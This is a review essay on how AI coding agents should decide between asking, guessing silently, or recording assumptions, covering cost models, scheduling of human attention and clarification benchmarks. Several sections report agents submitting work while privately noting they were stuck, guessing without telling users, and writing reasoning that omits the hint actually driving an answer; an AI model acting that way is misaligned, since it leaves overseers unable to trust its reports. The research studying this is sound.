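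The difficulty of review is also a reason not to assign the blame too quickly. Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could tamper with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that requiring commanders to weigh all this does not guarantee that they can. An owner who has dozens of entries to read before the shop opens may also be unable to weigh them all.

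### What asking and recording cost

Asking a question may be better than relying on a later review, even if the review usually works. The following calculation illustrates this with the shop example. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from a published study. It expresses every loss in minutes of the owner's time.

Asking costs an interruption plus a delay. Let that be 10 minutes in total, two for reading and answering the question and eight for the delay to the report, and assume that the answer is correct. Recording a guess costs

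m + p[rW + (1 − r)H]

where *m* is the time it takes to read the entry, *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *r* is the chance that the owner catches a wrong guess, *W* is the rework after a catch, and *H* is the harm if the owner misses it. The owner pays *m* for every entry, including the correct ones. The other costs arise only when the guess is wrong.

Let *p* be 0.2, *r* 0.6, *W* 30 minutes and *m* one minute. If a missed error loses 300 minutes, recording a guess loses an average of 1 + 0.2 × (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 300), or 28.6 minutes, nearly three times as much as asking. If a missed error loses only 30 minutes, recording loses an average of 7 minutes, which is less than asking. The table also includes a silent guess, which loses an average of *pH* because nobody reviews it.

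| Harm if the owner misses the error | Ask | Record the guess | Guess silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 50 minutes | 10 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 300 minutes | 10 | 28.6 | 60 |

When the harm is 30 minutes, a silent guess loses the least time. Repairing the error would take as much time as it saves, so the minute spent reading an entry is wasted. An entry is better than silence only if catching the error saves time, and its advantage over silence is p × r × (H − W) − m. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) uses a similar product to decide when to critique an agent's next step. It multiplies the chance that the step is wrong by the chance that the critique corrects it and by the average improvement from a correction.

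With the values above, recording a guess is better than both asking and staying silent only when a missed error loses between about 38 and 67 minutes. This range widens quickly if the owner catches more wrong guesses or if asking loses more time. If the owner caught nine wrong guesses in ten, recording would be the best choice up to a loss of 180 minutes. If the owner still caught six in ten, but the question had to wait all night and this lost 120 minutes, the upper limit would be about 1,440 minutes. The case for recording therefore depends heavily on the owner being hard to reach.

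Irreversibility raises *W*, the loss if the owner finds the error. Once the tax office has the figures, *W* is close to *H*, the loss if the owner misses the error, so the entry prevents almost no loss even if the owner is certain to read it. *W* also grows as the agent does more work based on the guess, so the same entry prevents more loss if the owner reads it at midnight than at six in the morning.

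The agent can also reduce the harm directly. If it builds the report but holds back the e-mail to the accountant, the case moves from the bottom row of the table towards the top. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a self-driving car unable to deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane.

The agent would have to estimate these quantities, and it lacks the information to estimate some of them. The harm depends on the accountant, whom the owner may never have mentioned. The chance that the owner catches a wrong guess depends on how the owner spends the morning. It probably also falls as the list gets longer, although the formula treats each entry separately.

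### One person shared by many agents

In the illustration, a question always takes 10 minutes. In practice, the time depends on when the person is free and how many other agents are waiting for an answer. Wang and colleagues built their model for this situation.

In the model, each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each period, an agent can either search the records once or complete one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing information. It can also submit its question, which then stays open. In each period, the person has a certain probability of being free and answers at most one question. A central controller decides what each agent does and which question the person answers. It tries to minimise the expected total of the penalties for each period in which a task remains unfinished, each search, each question submitted and each answer.

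The records may not contain the answer at all. Let *p* now stand for the probability that they do (and no longer for the chance of a wrong guess), and let α be the chance that a single search finds an answer that is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The numerator is the probability that the answer is in the records, that *k* searches have missed it, and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that *k* searches fail, either because the answer isn't there or because they missed it. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next search finds the answer is 0.30 at first, 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two. Each failure makes it more likely that the old sales reports never named a time zone.

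An agent with no other work should search until a certain number of searches have failed, then ask. That number depends largely on the penalty for disturbing the person. In one example, each period of delay carries a penalty of 1 and each search a penalty of 0.1. The agent asks at once if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. After asking, it keeps searching whenever the person isn't free, until five searches have failed.

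Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an agent with none. Suppose that a period of delay, a submitted question and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. A single search shows whether the records contain the answer, which they do half the time, and the person is free in half of all periods. An agent with no work left should search first, for an expected penalty of 3.1, compared with 3.3 for asking first. With one unit of work left, it should ask first, for an expected penalty of 3.55, compared with 3.60 for searching first. This is because the agent can work while it waits for an answer but not while it searches. The agent that builds the sales report should therefore ask about the time zone as soon as it notices the gap and design the page layout while it waits.

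This makes the number of questions a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's time. In the same example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with the unit of extra work, but asking is still the better policy. Letting the agent withdraw an open question has a similar effect, because an early question is less of a burden if a successful search can cancel it. The argument also favours early records, because an owner who can see an entry as soon as the agent writes it can correct it while the agent is busy with something else.

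When several agents have questions, somebody has to decide which one the person should answer first. Wang and colleagues show that no score based only on a question's own task, such as its urgency, always gives the right order. In their counterexample, adapted to the shop, the time-zone question is urgent, and old reports probably contain the answer (a probability of 0.75). A question about combining a coupon with a loyalty discount is less urgent, and the records probably don't settle it (a probability of 0.10 that they do). If only these two are waiting, the owner should answer the time-zone question first, because the expected total cost is 6.100, against 6.135 for the reverse order.

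Suppose a third agent now needs something unimportant that only the owner knows. It becomes best for the owner to answer the coupon question first, at 7.360 against 7.650 for starting with the time zone. While the owner deals with the coupon, the sales agent searches, and three times in four it finds the time zone, which leaves the owner free for the third question. The first two tasks haven't changed, so a score based only on each task would put them in the wrong order in one of the two cases.

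Finding the exact best plan becomes impractical as tasks are added, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. The Pairwise Coordination Policy approximates the best plan by solving smaller problems. It calculates the penalty for each task as if that task had the person to itself, and then the extra penalty when each pair of tasks shares the person. For example, if two stalled tasks incur penalties of 4 and 1 per period of delay and the person is free half the time, the task with the lower penalty waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. The policy adds the single-task and pair penalties to estimate the future penalty from any situation. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future penalties.

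The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack the information they need. When no search can succeed and every answer has to come from the person, it is within a factor of two of the optimum. There is no such general guarantee while searches can still succeed. Individual cases can be checked, but the check takes about as much computation as finding the exact solution.

On 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, the controller did much better than the guarantee, with a cost that was on average 0.07% above the optimum and never more than 1.87% above it. Its cost was on average 18% lower than that of always asking, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order. With 48 tasks, the saving over always asking reached 59%. These results assume that the controller is given the correct values for how likely a search is to succeed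 and how often the person is free. When its value for the person's availability was 0.2 too low, its worst-case cost was about 10% above the optimum.

Wang and colleagues also ran the policy with real language models. Agents based on gpt-6.1-sol, called through Codex, had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver within a time limit that the manager, played by a script, hadn't stated. The agents made no errors in extracting the 640 quotes, doing the 640 cost calculations or choosing suppliers, so the differences in cost came only from coordination. When the manager was free in a quarter of periods and searches were cheap, the policy saved 27% on average compared with always asking. When the manager was always free and searches were expensive, it saved nothing, because asking every question was already the best plan. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the results varied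 widely within most settings. Every agent was also told what information was missing, so the experiment didn't test whether agents notice a gap by themselves.

Agents in the model cannot guess. They must find the information or get it from the person, and the model assumes that whatever they obtain is correct. The case study suggests how much this restriction may matter. When searches were expensive, the average cost under the pairwise policy was 13.4 if the manager was always free and 40.3 if the manager was free a quarter of the time. Better coordination could do little to reduce most of that difference, because the tasks had to wait for the manager. An agent that guessed a delivery limit and recorded the guess would have finished without waiting, but some of its purchases would have been wrong.

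Wang and colleagues suggest this for future work and say that it would make the decision to ask a choice between preventing errors and repairing them. Adding the option would be harder than inserting the cost formula from the shop example, because in that formula a person's being hard to reach raises only the cost of asking. Someone who is rarely free to answer questions is also rarely free to read records, so *r* falls and *W* rises while the entries wait. Reading also uses the same limited attention as answering. An owner who spends the first half-hour of the day on one agent's assumption list can't answer other agents' questions during that time.

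### Rules based on the value of an answer

In another line of research, the agent can act without knowing the answer. It asks a question only if the answer would improve its decision enough to justify asking. This principle, called the value of information, dates to 1960s decision theory. Wang and colleagues credit Horvitz with an early application to software assistants in 1999, when he argued for using decision theory to choose between acting and engaging the user.

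*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned the principle into a procedure for language models. The model lists the things the user might mean and gives each a probability. It works out the expected result of the best action it could take now. For each possible question, it then goes through the possible answers, revises the probabilities after each one, and averages the results of the best action in each case. The improvement over acting now, minus a fixed penalty per question, is the net value of asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value.

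In the shop example, a guess has a 0.2 probability of being wrong. If a wrong guess loses 300 minutes, a correct answer saves 60 minutes on average. Asking takes 10 minutes, so the agent asks. If a wrong guess loses 30 minutes, the answer saves only 6 on average, so the agent acts without asking. The rule compares asking only with a silent guess. It ignores a later review that might catch the error, so it can make the agent ask too often. If a wrong guess loses 60 minutes, the answer saves 12 on average and the rule recommends asking, but a recorded guess would lose only 9.4 minutes on average, less than the 10 that asking takes.

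Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess at an animal, the agent kept asking about a patient for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped.

The procedure did worse when the penalty for asking was high, as it would be when the agent's owner is asleep. In the guessing and diagnosis tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable in the medical task than in the animal game. They acknowledge that their fixed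 penalty per question is a simplification. The tenth question carries the same penalty as the first, and a question at 3 a.m. would carry the same penalty as one at noon.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the fields an agent fills in when it calls a tool. Suppose a reporting tool has a time-zone field with three permitted values and the instruction doesn't specify one. Each value has a probability of one third. A clear answer raises the probability of the right value to 1, so the question is worth the increase, two thirds. The agent subtracts a penalty if it has asked about the same field before, and stops asking when the best remaining question is worth too little. On ambiguous requests to agents based on GPT-4o, this method got 59.7% of tool calls fully right, compared with 55.7% for the best alternative,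 and asked 1.39 questions per task instead of 2.56.

That saves the user some effort, but the method doesn't account for the consequences that matter most in the shop. It values a correct tool call at 1 whether an error would delay a report or delete a database. It penalizes only repeated questions, so the first question about any field carries no penalty, even if it wakes the owner. The method also depends on the tool having a field for the missing information. A coding agent that writes the sales query uses a tool for editing files, which might have fields only for the file name and the new text. Once the agent fills in both, the calculated uncertainty is zero, even though the information is still missing.

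Some gaps in what an agent knows don't need the user's attention. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about facts the agent could check, and directs the agent to ask, verify or act accordingly. For example, the agent can check the shop's files to see whether last year's report used New York time, but the owner decides whether this year's report should too.

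*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest published model to guessing with later review. In its method, REVOIR, acting is also a way to get information, since a user who sees a wrong result may correct it. The value of acting is the expected value of the action itself plus the expected improvement after a correction, minus the burden of the correction on the user. The agent asks only if asking is worth more than acting.

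A test of this used 2,000 ambiguous questions like those people type into search engines. In one version the assistant's first answer ended the conversation, and in the other the user could correct it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method tested asked more questions and needed more clarifications overall. Asking first often brings no benefit when corrections take little effort, and only REVOIR, which took that effort into account, made use of this.

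This supports the idea that review can replace a question, but the conditions suited review very well. A language model played the user and read each answer as soon as it arrived. Human annotators who judged the same answers agreed with the model on whether to accept them in 72 of 89 cases. A wrong answer also did no damage before it was corrected, because nobody had built anything on it. In the shop example's terms, *r* was high and *W* was small.

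A coding agent's overnight work is different because its many steps depend on one another. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that REVOIR looks only one step ahead and can't yet fully mix questions with actions that leave the task unfinished. In their second test, on household cooking tasks, the assistant asked all its questions before committing to a plan, and the user couldn't correct the plan afterwards. Their model also has no equivalent of Wang and colleagues' busy manager. A model of whether the sales agent should ask at midnight or leave an entry for the morning would need to include both a person who is often away and a correction that gets harder to make until that person returns.

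## Experiments on agents: whether they notice and state their guesses

In Wang and colleagues' case study, the researchers told the agents choosing suppliers which fact they lacked. The agent that builds the sales report isn't told, so it can record its choice of UTC only if it notices that the instruction left the time zone open. In 2026 several groups tested this ability by removing information from tasks and observing the agents. Nearly all of these tests count the questions agents ask, so an agent that writes "assumed UTC" in its final message scores the same as one that writes nothing.

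### How the tests remove information

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) starts from 750 short programming problems. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each one three times: once without its goal, once without some technical constraints, and once with a vague term such as "clean up" in place of a precise one. Three senior engineers reviewed the 2,250 results. Each task comes with a list of the facts needed to resolve it, and the main scores measure what share of those facts the agent's questions cover. In one setting the agent has a single reply in which to ask questions, and in the other it converses with a scripted user.

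*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks, including office work in a simulated company and repairs to real code. A language model splits each instruction into pieces and estimates how critical each piece is and how easily an agent could guess it. The software deletes one or two pieces to create a variant of the task, then runs agents on it. If every attempt fails, the missing information was critical, and if every attempt succeeds, the agents could infer it and the variant counts as benign. Pu and colleagues released 285 variants, along with a simulated user who answers questions only about the deleted pieces.

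This procedure drops a variant as a new task if all attempts reach the same "wrong" result and a model judges that the result satisfies the shortened instruction. That makes sense when "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", but it would probably also exclude cases that matter here, such as the sales report. Agents that all grouped orders by UTC date would have done what the instruction asked. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, describe a related problem with tools that detect gaps by comparing several solutions to the same prompt. If a model interprets the prompt the same way every time, its solutions agree and the tool finds no gap.

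The most demanding test is *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. Trained annotators put three to five gaps, called blockers, into each of 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half software repairs. About 42% of the blockers are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one query, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how quick they have to be. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who gives the answer if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

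HiL-Bench scores agents on recall (*R*), the share of blockers they resolve by asking, and precision (*P*), the share of their questions that target a blocker. The combined score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An agent that resolves 80% of the blockers by asking fifty questions, 8% of them relevant, scores only 14.5%.

### Gaps that agents miss

In ClarEval, the eleven agents' first replies covered 77% to 87% of the main intentions behind the tasks, but only 54% to 66% of the missing technical constraints. An unstated time zone would count as a missing constraint. These figures probably overstate the agents' ability to notice gaps, because the tasks were short and a shared instruction encouraged the agents to seek clarification.

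In HiL-Bench, agents had to notice the gaps while they worked. The table shows the share of blockers they resolved. It also shows the share of tasks they solved in at least one of three attempts, first when they were given all the information and then when they had to ask for it.

| Model | Queries: blockers resolved | Queries solved: informed / asking | Software: blockers resolved | Software solved: informed / asking |
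|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 86% / 5% | 24% | 67% / 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 86% / 17% | 27% | 67% / 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 89% / 35% | 36% | 85% / 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 91% / 39% | 35% | 69% / 9% |

The sharp drop in solved tasks overstates how often agents fail to notice blockers. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solve without asking, and an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four independent blockers would resolve all four only 13% of the time. The share of blockers resolved is a more useful measure for an assumption record, since a list of three gaps out of five is still worth reading. On software tasks, though, even the best model asked about little more than a third of the blockers.

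Many gaps aren't visible in the instruction. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases or business rules, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that writes its plan from the instruction alone would therefore list few of the assumptions it will later make. This is good evidence for letting the agent read the database before it plans, as Gemini CLI's plan mode does.

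The wording of the instruction matters too. Pu and colleagues report that vague references such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail entirely might let them recognise that something was missing. ClarEval reports a small difference in the same direction. GPT-4o wrote correct code for 6.7% of the problems with vague terms and about 10% of those with a missing goal or constraint, compared with 89% once the problems had been clarified. "Business day" is a vague term that sounds like a definition, so the agent has little reason to question it.

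By May 2026, the same group at Scale AI had tested commercial coding agents with newer models on HiL-Bench tasks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 rarely used their question tools under default settings, partly because the surrounding software discouraged or prevented questions once implementation had begun. The researchers then added a custom question tool and much stronger instructions. When Codex was told that it must ask or fail the task, its success rate rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code's success rate rose from 3% to 15% at best.

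So Codex could have caught much of what it missed. Claude Code improved for a different reason. The original instruction let agents skip a question if they could find the answer in the code, and Claude Code asked more when the researchers told agents not to skip questions even if the code implied an answer. It had apparently been treating its own inferences as answers. The sales agent could do the same with the time zone if it found UTC in the orders table, considered the question settled and recorded nothing. An instruction to "list your assumptions" wouldn't catch this. The agent might report it if asked to list everything it inferred from the code rather than was told by the owner, but that list would be much longer.

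### Giving the detection to a second agent

A model that is writing code has less attention left for noticing missing information. In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent navigate and edit the code while another looked for signs that information was missing. They tested the pair on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, in which the instructions lacked important details. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

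*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog's account of the revised paper, gives the missing comparison figures. An agent that could not ask questions solved 54.8% of tasks, and one with complete instructions solved 70.4%, so the pair recovered nearly all of the loss caused by incomplete instructions. The pair asked questions in 68.8% of tasks, about three per task. It solved 76.9% of the remaining tasks, almost the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent that could not ask, which suggests that the pair was right not to ask about them.

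I would not read this as a solution to the problem, and there are two reasons for caution.

Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems. An agent may therefore fill in a removed detail from memory and appear to need no help. *CONTRA* (2026), which tested clarification methods on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and other models, reports that Edwards and Schuster's approach often misses necessary questions.

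The division of labour should still suit assumption records well, because a second agent could write an entry whenever it detected a gap, without interrupting anyone. Trinh and colleagues took another route and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding it for each question that addressed a blocker, penalising it for irrelevant questions and adding a bonus for the share of blockers found. The model improved on tasks it hadn't seen, and training on database queries also improved its performance on software tasks.

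### Gaps that agents see but don't report

An agent can also notice a gap and carry on without telling anyone. Trinh and colleagues had a language model judge classify more than 3,600 failed attempts on HiL-Bench. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and gave little sign of doubt. By contrast, in 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that the judge put under "alignment", one of its three broad categories, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

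These failures call for different remedies. If the agent never noticed the gap, its session contains nothing about it to extract. If it did notice, the reasoning text may already state the doubt, and software could find it there and copy it into the record. Trinh and colleagues don't report how often Claude's final submission mentioned the problem, so Claude may have told the user in some of these cases.

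Instructions can push an agent towards guessing. In one condition, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer. In another, they told it that the user was a very busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, and that it should "make a reasonable assumption" about minor details. Over 300 attempts, the number of questions fell from 266 to 124, and the average gain in partial-progress score from asking fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. The busy executive resembles the shop owner at night, but the instruction didn't tell the agent to write down what it assumed, so the experiment didn't test recording.

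Models differ greatly in how often they ask. In the same study, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% to 97% of attempts, depending on the task type, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of the attempts on one type and in none of the code repairs. A low rate doesn't prove that an agent guessed badly, since 35 of the 100 code-repair variants were benign.

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to observing whether agents state their guesses. The researchers ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, with a language model playing the user. A second model then labelled each session on 23 aspects of behaviour, including how the agent handled missing information. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, although the smaller ones did so less. Qwen and Google's models often guessed at missing information without asking the user or saying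 so. In one example from the paper, a traveller books accommodation and only then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

The labels are reasonably trustworthy, as the labelling model agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 84% of the cases where there was a majority. They also show that language models don't always leave their assumptions unstated. But one label for a whole session doesn't show how many of its assumptions the agent told the user about, and trip planning involves far fewer hidden choices than an overnight coding session.

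### Important guesses in long lists

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project that used AI agents to prove properties of xv6, a small operating system. Near the end, the team asked an agent whether all the projects in progress were complete and expected it to say yes. Instead, it told them about a substantial issue that was already in the design document. The team hadn't read that document in full because it contained a long list of irrelevant low-level details.

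Here the agent had noticed the problem and written it down, but the people didn't know about it until a question forced the agent to decide whether the work was finished. This is a single case, but it suggests an easy way to supplement any long record. The shop owner could ask in the morning, "Is there anything here that would make the January totals wrong?"

No benchmark described here measures how often a trivial entry hides an important one. The closest measure is precision in HiL-Bench, the share of a model's questions that targeted a blocker. On software tasks, it was 26% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about half for the other three models. An assumption list with Opus 4.6's precision would contain about three irrelevant entries for every useful one. Irrelevant entries are more tolerable than irrelevant interruptions because an owner can skip each one in seconds, but the time adds up when several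 agents have worked all night.

Making an agent more alert to missing information tends to make it ask more unnecessary questions. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave a language agent 50 written briefs for mechanical parts to turn into exact specifications for design software. Letting the agent ask a simulated engineer for facts corrected all the remaining errors of the main model tested, but the agent also asked many questions about briefs that were already complete. Automatic checks could not replace clarification, because the wrong specifications passed all the rules for a valid problem. For example, a mounting pad that nobody requested can still be valid engineering.

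An agent could rank its entries by how much depends on them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, predicts that asking people about every decision would overburden them. It leaves to future work the threshold for interrupting users and how to make them aware of assumptions that fall below it. A ranking also relies on the agent's own estimate of what matters, so an agent that thinks of UTC as a formatting detail will put it near the bottom.

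### No test of a complete list

No published experiment appears to have asked agents to list their assumptions and then scored the lists for completeness. The benchmarks above measure whether agents ask questions, and AgentHabit measures whether they tend to state assumptions at all. The developers who checked part of Wu's list confirmed almost every item, but their check does not show how many assumptions the list missed. *HiddenLens* (2026) looks for unstated assumptions in software requirements, not in the choices an agent later makes.

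An agent's score for asking questions is a poor measure of whether it states its guesses. An agent may write down a doubt that it considers too small to ask about, so its list would be more complete than its questions suggest. It may also ask about a point when a tool invites it to, but omit that point from its final message. Only a direct test would show which effect is larger.

Such a test could reuse HiL-Bench. The researcher would remove the question tool, tell the agent to finish the work and list its assumptions, and check how many of the registered blockers appear in the list with enough detail to correct them. Precision would be harder to score because the registry contains only the gaps that annotators planted. Even short programs contain several assumptions, as Wu found, so a correct entry about some other choice would be scored as a false positive. People would have to judge those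 entries one by one.

*Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics that has to record its reading of a problem before it derives anything. A checking component looks for assumptions without an entry. Its developers concede that, even with both measures, the system may still fail to recognise that it made a choice.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

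An agent might record its choice by writing, "I used UTC because the orders table does." The table may use UTC even if that fact had no influence on the choice. Perhaps the model uses UTC in most code it writes and found out what the table uses afterwards.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this kind of mismatch by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. They looked at the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning argued for the answer without mentioning the hint that had produced it. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

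METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a more favourable conclusion later that year in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It found that written reasoning was informative when the task was too complex for a model to do without writing out the steps. The two results are compatible, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it but can't so easily do a long calculation that way. A model can choose a time zone in a single step, so its stated reason for that choice is less reliable.

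Models also describe their general habits poorly. Song and colleagues asked models how they typically behave and compared the answers with the recorded sessions. The answers matched the models' most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 aspects compared. An owner therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's assurance that it always reports its assumptions.

The reason in an entry is still useful if the owner reads it as evidence for the guess rather than as an account of how the agent arrived at it. Anyone can check the claim "The orders table uses UTC", and the owner can use the action log to check whether the agent searched for a company setting. The alternatives and the effect on January's totals are just as useful whatever led the agent to UTC.

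The true cause matters more when the owner wants to predict the agent's next choice. An agent that copies the database's time zone would use New York time for a shop whose database uses it, but an agent that uses UTC out of habit would not. The owner can't tell from the entry which kind of agent it is. A developer could find out by changing the database's time zone, running the task again and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

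## Experiments on agents: what a late correction recovers

Suppose the shop owner reads the entry about UTC and replies "Use New York time" when the agent is 70% of the way through the sales report. How much this correction helps depends on what the agent has already built on UTC and how it responds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by withholding a fact from agents and supplying it partway through the work.

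### Supplying the missing fact partway

The 84 tasks came from the collection that Pu and colleagues made by deleting details from complete instructions. The agent looks things up and processes data with online tools in 36 of them, which come from the MCP-Atlas benchmark. Another 30 are office jobs in a simulated company, and 18 are repairs to real code (SWE-Bench Pro). Gulati and colleagues sort the deleted details into goals (what to deliver), inputs (where the data is), constraints (rules and thresholds, such as the time zone of a business day) and context.

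GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three kinds of task, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the tool tasks. Newer models have since replaced all four. Across seven conditions, each model had the full instruction from the start, never received the missing detail, or received it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the work. With three attempts per condition, there were more than 6,000 runs.

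The user gave the detail in a casual remark, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment isolates the effect of timing from the ability to notice a gap. It also doesn't test most of the functions of an assumption record, because the user sends the correction whether or not the agent has written anything down or anybody has read it.

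Each percentage is a share of the average number of actions the same model needed for the same task when it had the full instruction. The tool tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so a correction at 10% came after the first or second action, and a correction at 50% came after three to ten actions.

### How commitment limits a correction

Gulati and colleagues explain their expectations with a simple model. Let *d* be the kind of detail that is missing and *t* the point at which the agent receives it. Commitment, written C_d(t), is here counted in actions, as the share of those taken so far that depend on *d*. The value of the information, VOI_d(t), is the improvement in the agent's chance of success from receiving it at that point. The model then sets an upper limit:

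VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) · (1 − C_d(t))

Suppose knowing the time zone from the start would raise the sales agent's chance of a correct report from 0.40 to 0.80, a gain of 0.40. The agent has taken 40 actions, and 10 of them depend on the time zone because they query the orders or add up daily totals. Commitment is therefore 10/40 = 0.25, so a correction now can add at most 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, which would bring the chance to 0.70. If 30 of the 40 actions depended on the time zone, the correction could add at most 0.10.

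The researchers predicted from this model that corrections to goals would lose their value quickly, since the goal shapes almost everything an agent does. Corrections to inputs would lose value more slowly, because only some steps use the data and an agent can find part of it by exploring. Constraints were harder to predict, because an agent may break a rule without any sign that the rule exists, and changing finished work to comply may take more effort than the information is worth.

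The limit assumes that the agent cannot undo committed actions. This holds for an e-mail to the accountant but not for a database query, which the agent can rewrite in a minute. Where an agent can redo its work, a late correction may recover the full value, though with extra actions, and the inequality no longer holds. The researchers did not measure commitment directly, so their results show how the value of a correction changed with time but not whether commitment caused the change.

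### What the corrections were worth

The scores below give the share of task-and-model pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing detail | Kind of task | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tool use | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input | Tool use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
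| Goal | Code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input | Code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | Code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Input | Office work | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In the tool tasks, the results for a missing goal matched the prediction. A correction after the first action or two recovered nearly all of the loss, but one made 30% of the way through the task recovered only a quarter, and one made at 70% recovered nothing. One task asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis, and without further guidance the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. An agent told at 10% to use CSV produced the right file. By the halfway point, two of the three models had built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all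 three had finished in the wrong format.

Inputs in the same tasks lost value more gradually, from 0.46 to 0.25. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and work it out, so it depends less on being told.

Late corrections appear to work much better in the code repairs. Agents given a constraint 90% of the way through scored 0.68, against 0.56 for agents that never received it, so the correction recovered about half of the loss. A goal supplied at the same point recovered about two thirds. Under the commitment model, that would mean at most a third of the agent's actions had depended on the goal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that goals shape everything an agent does. The agents more likely went back and changed their code.

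One reason to discount this result somewhat is that some of the code repairs took a fully informed agent only one action. For these repairs, all five corrections arrived after that first action, so these tasks cannot show any loss from delay, and they flatten the curves for code.

Several other comparisons were uninformative. For constraints in the tool tasks, fully informed agents did no better than uninformed ones (both scored 0.12), so a correction had nothing to recover. The office jobs were so hard that even fully informed agents scored at most 0.29, and a correction about the goal made no visible difference at any point. The comparison for missing context covered few tasks.

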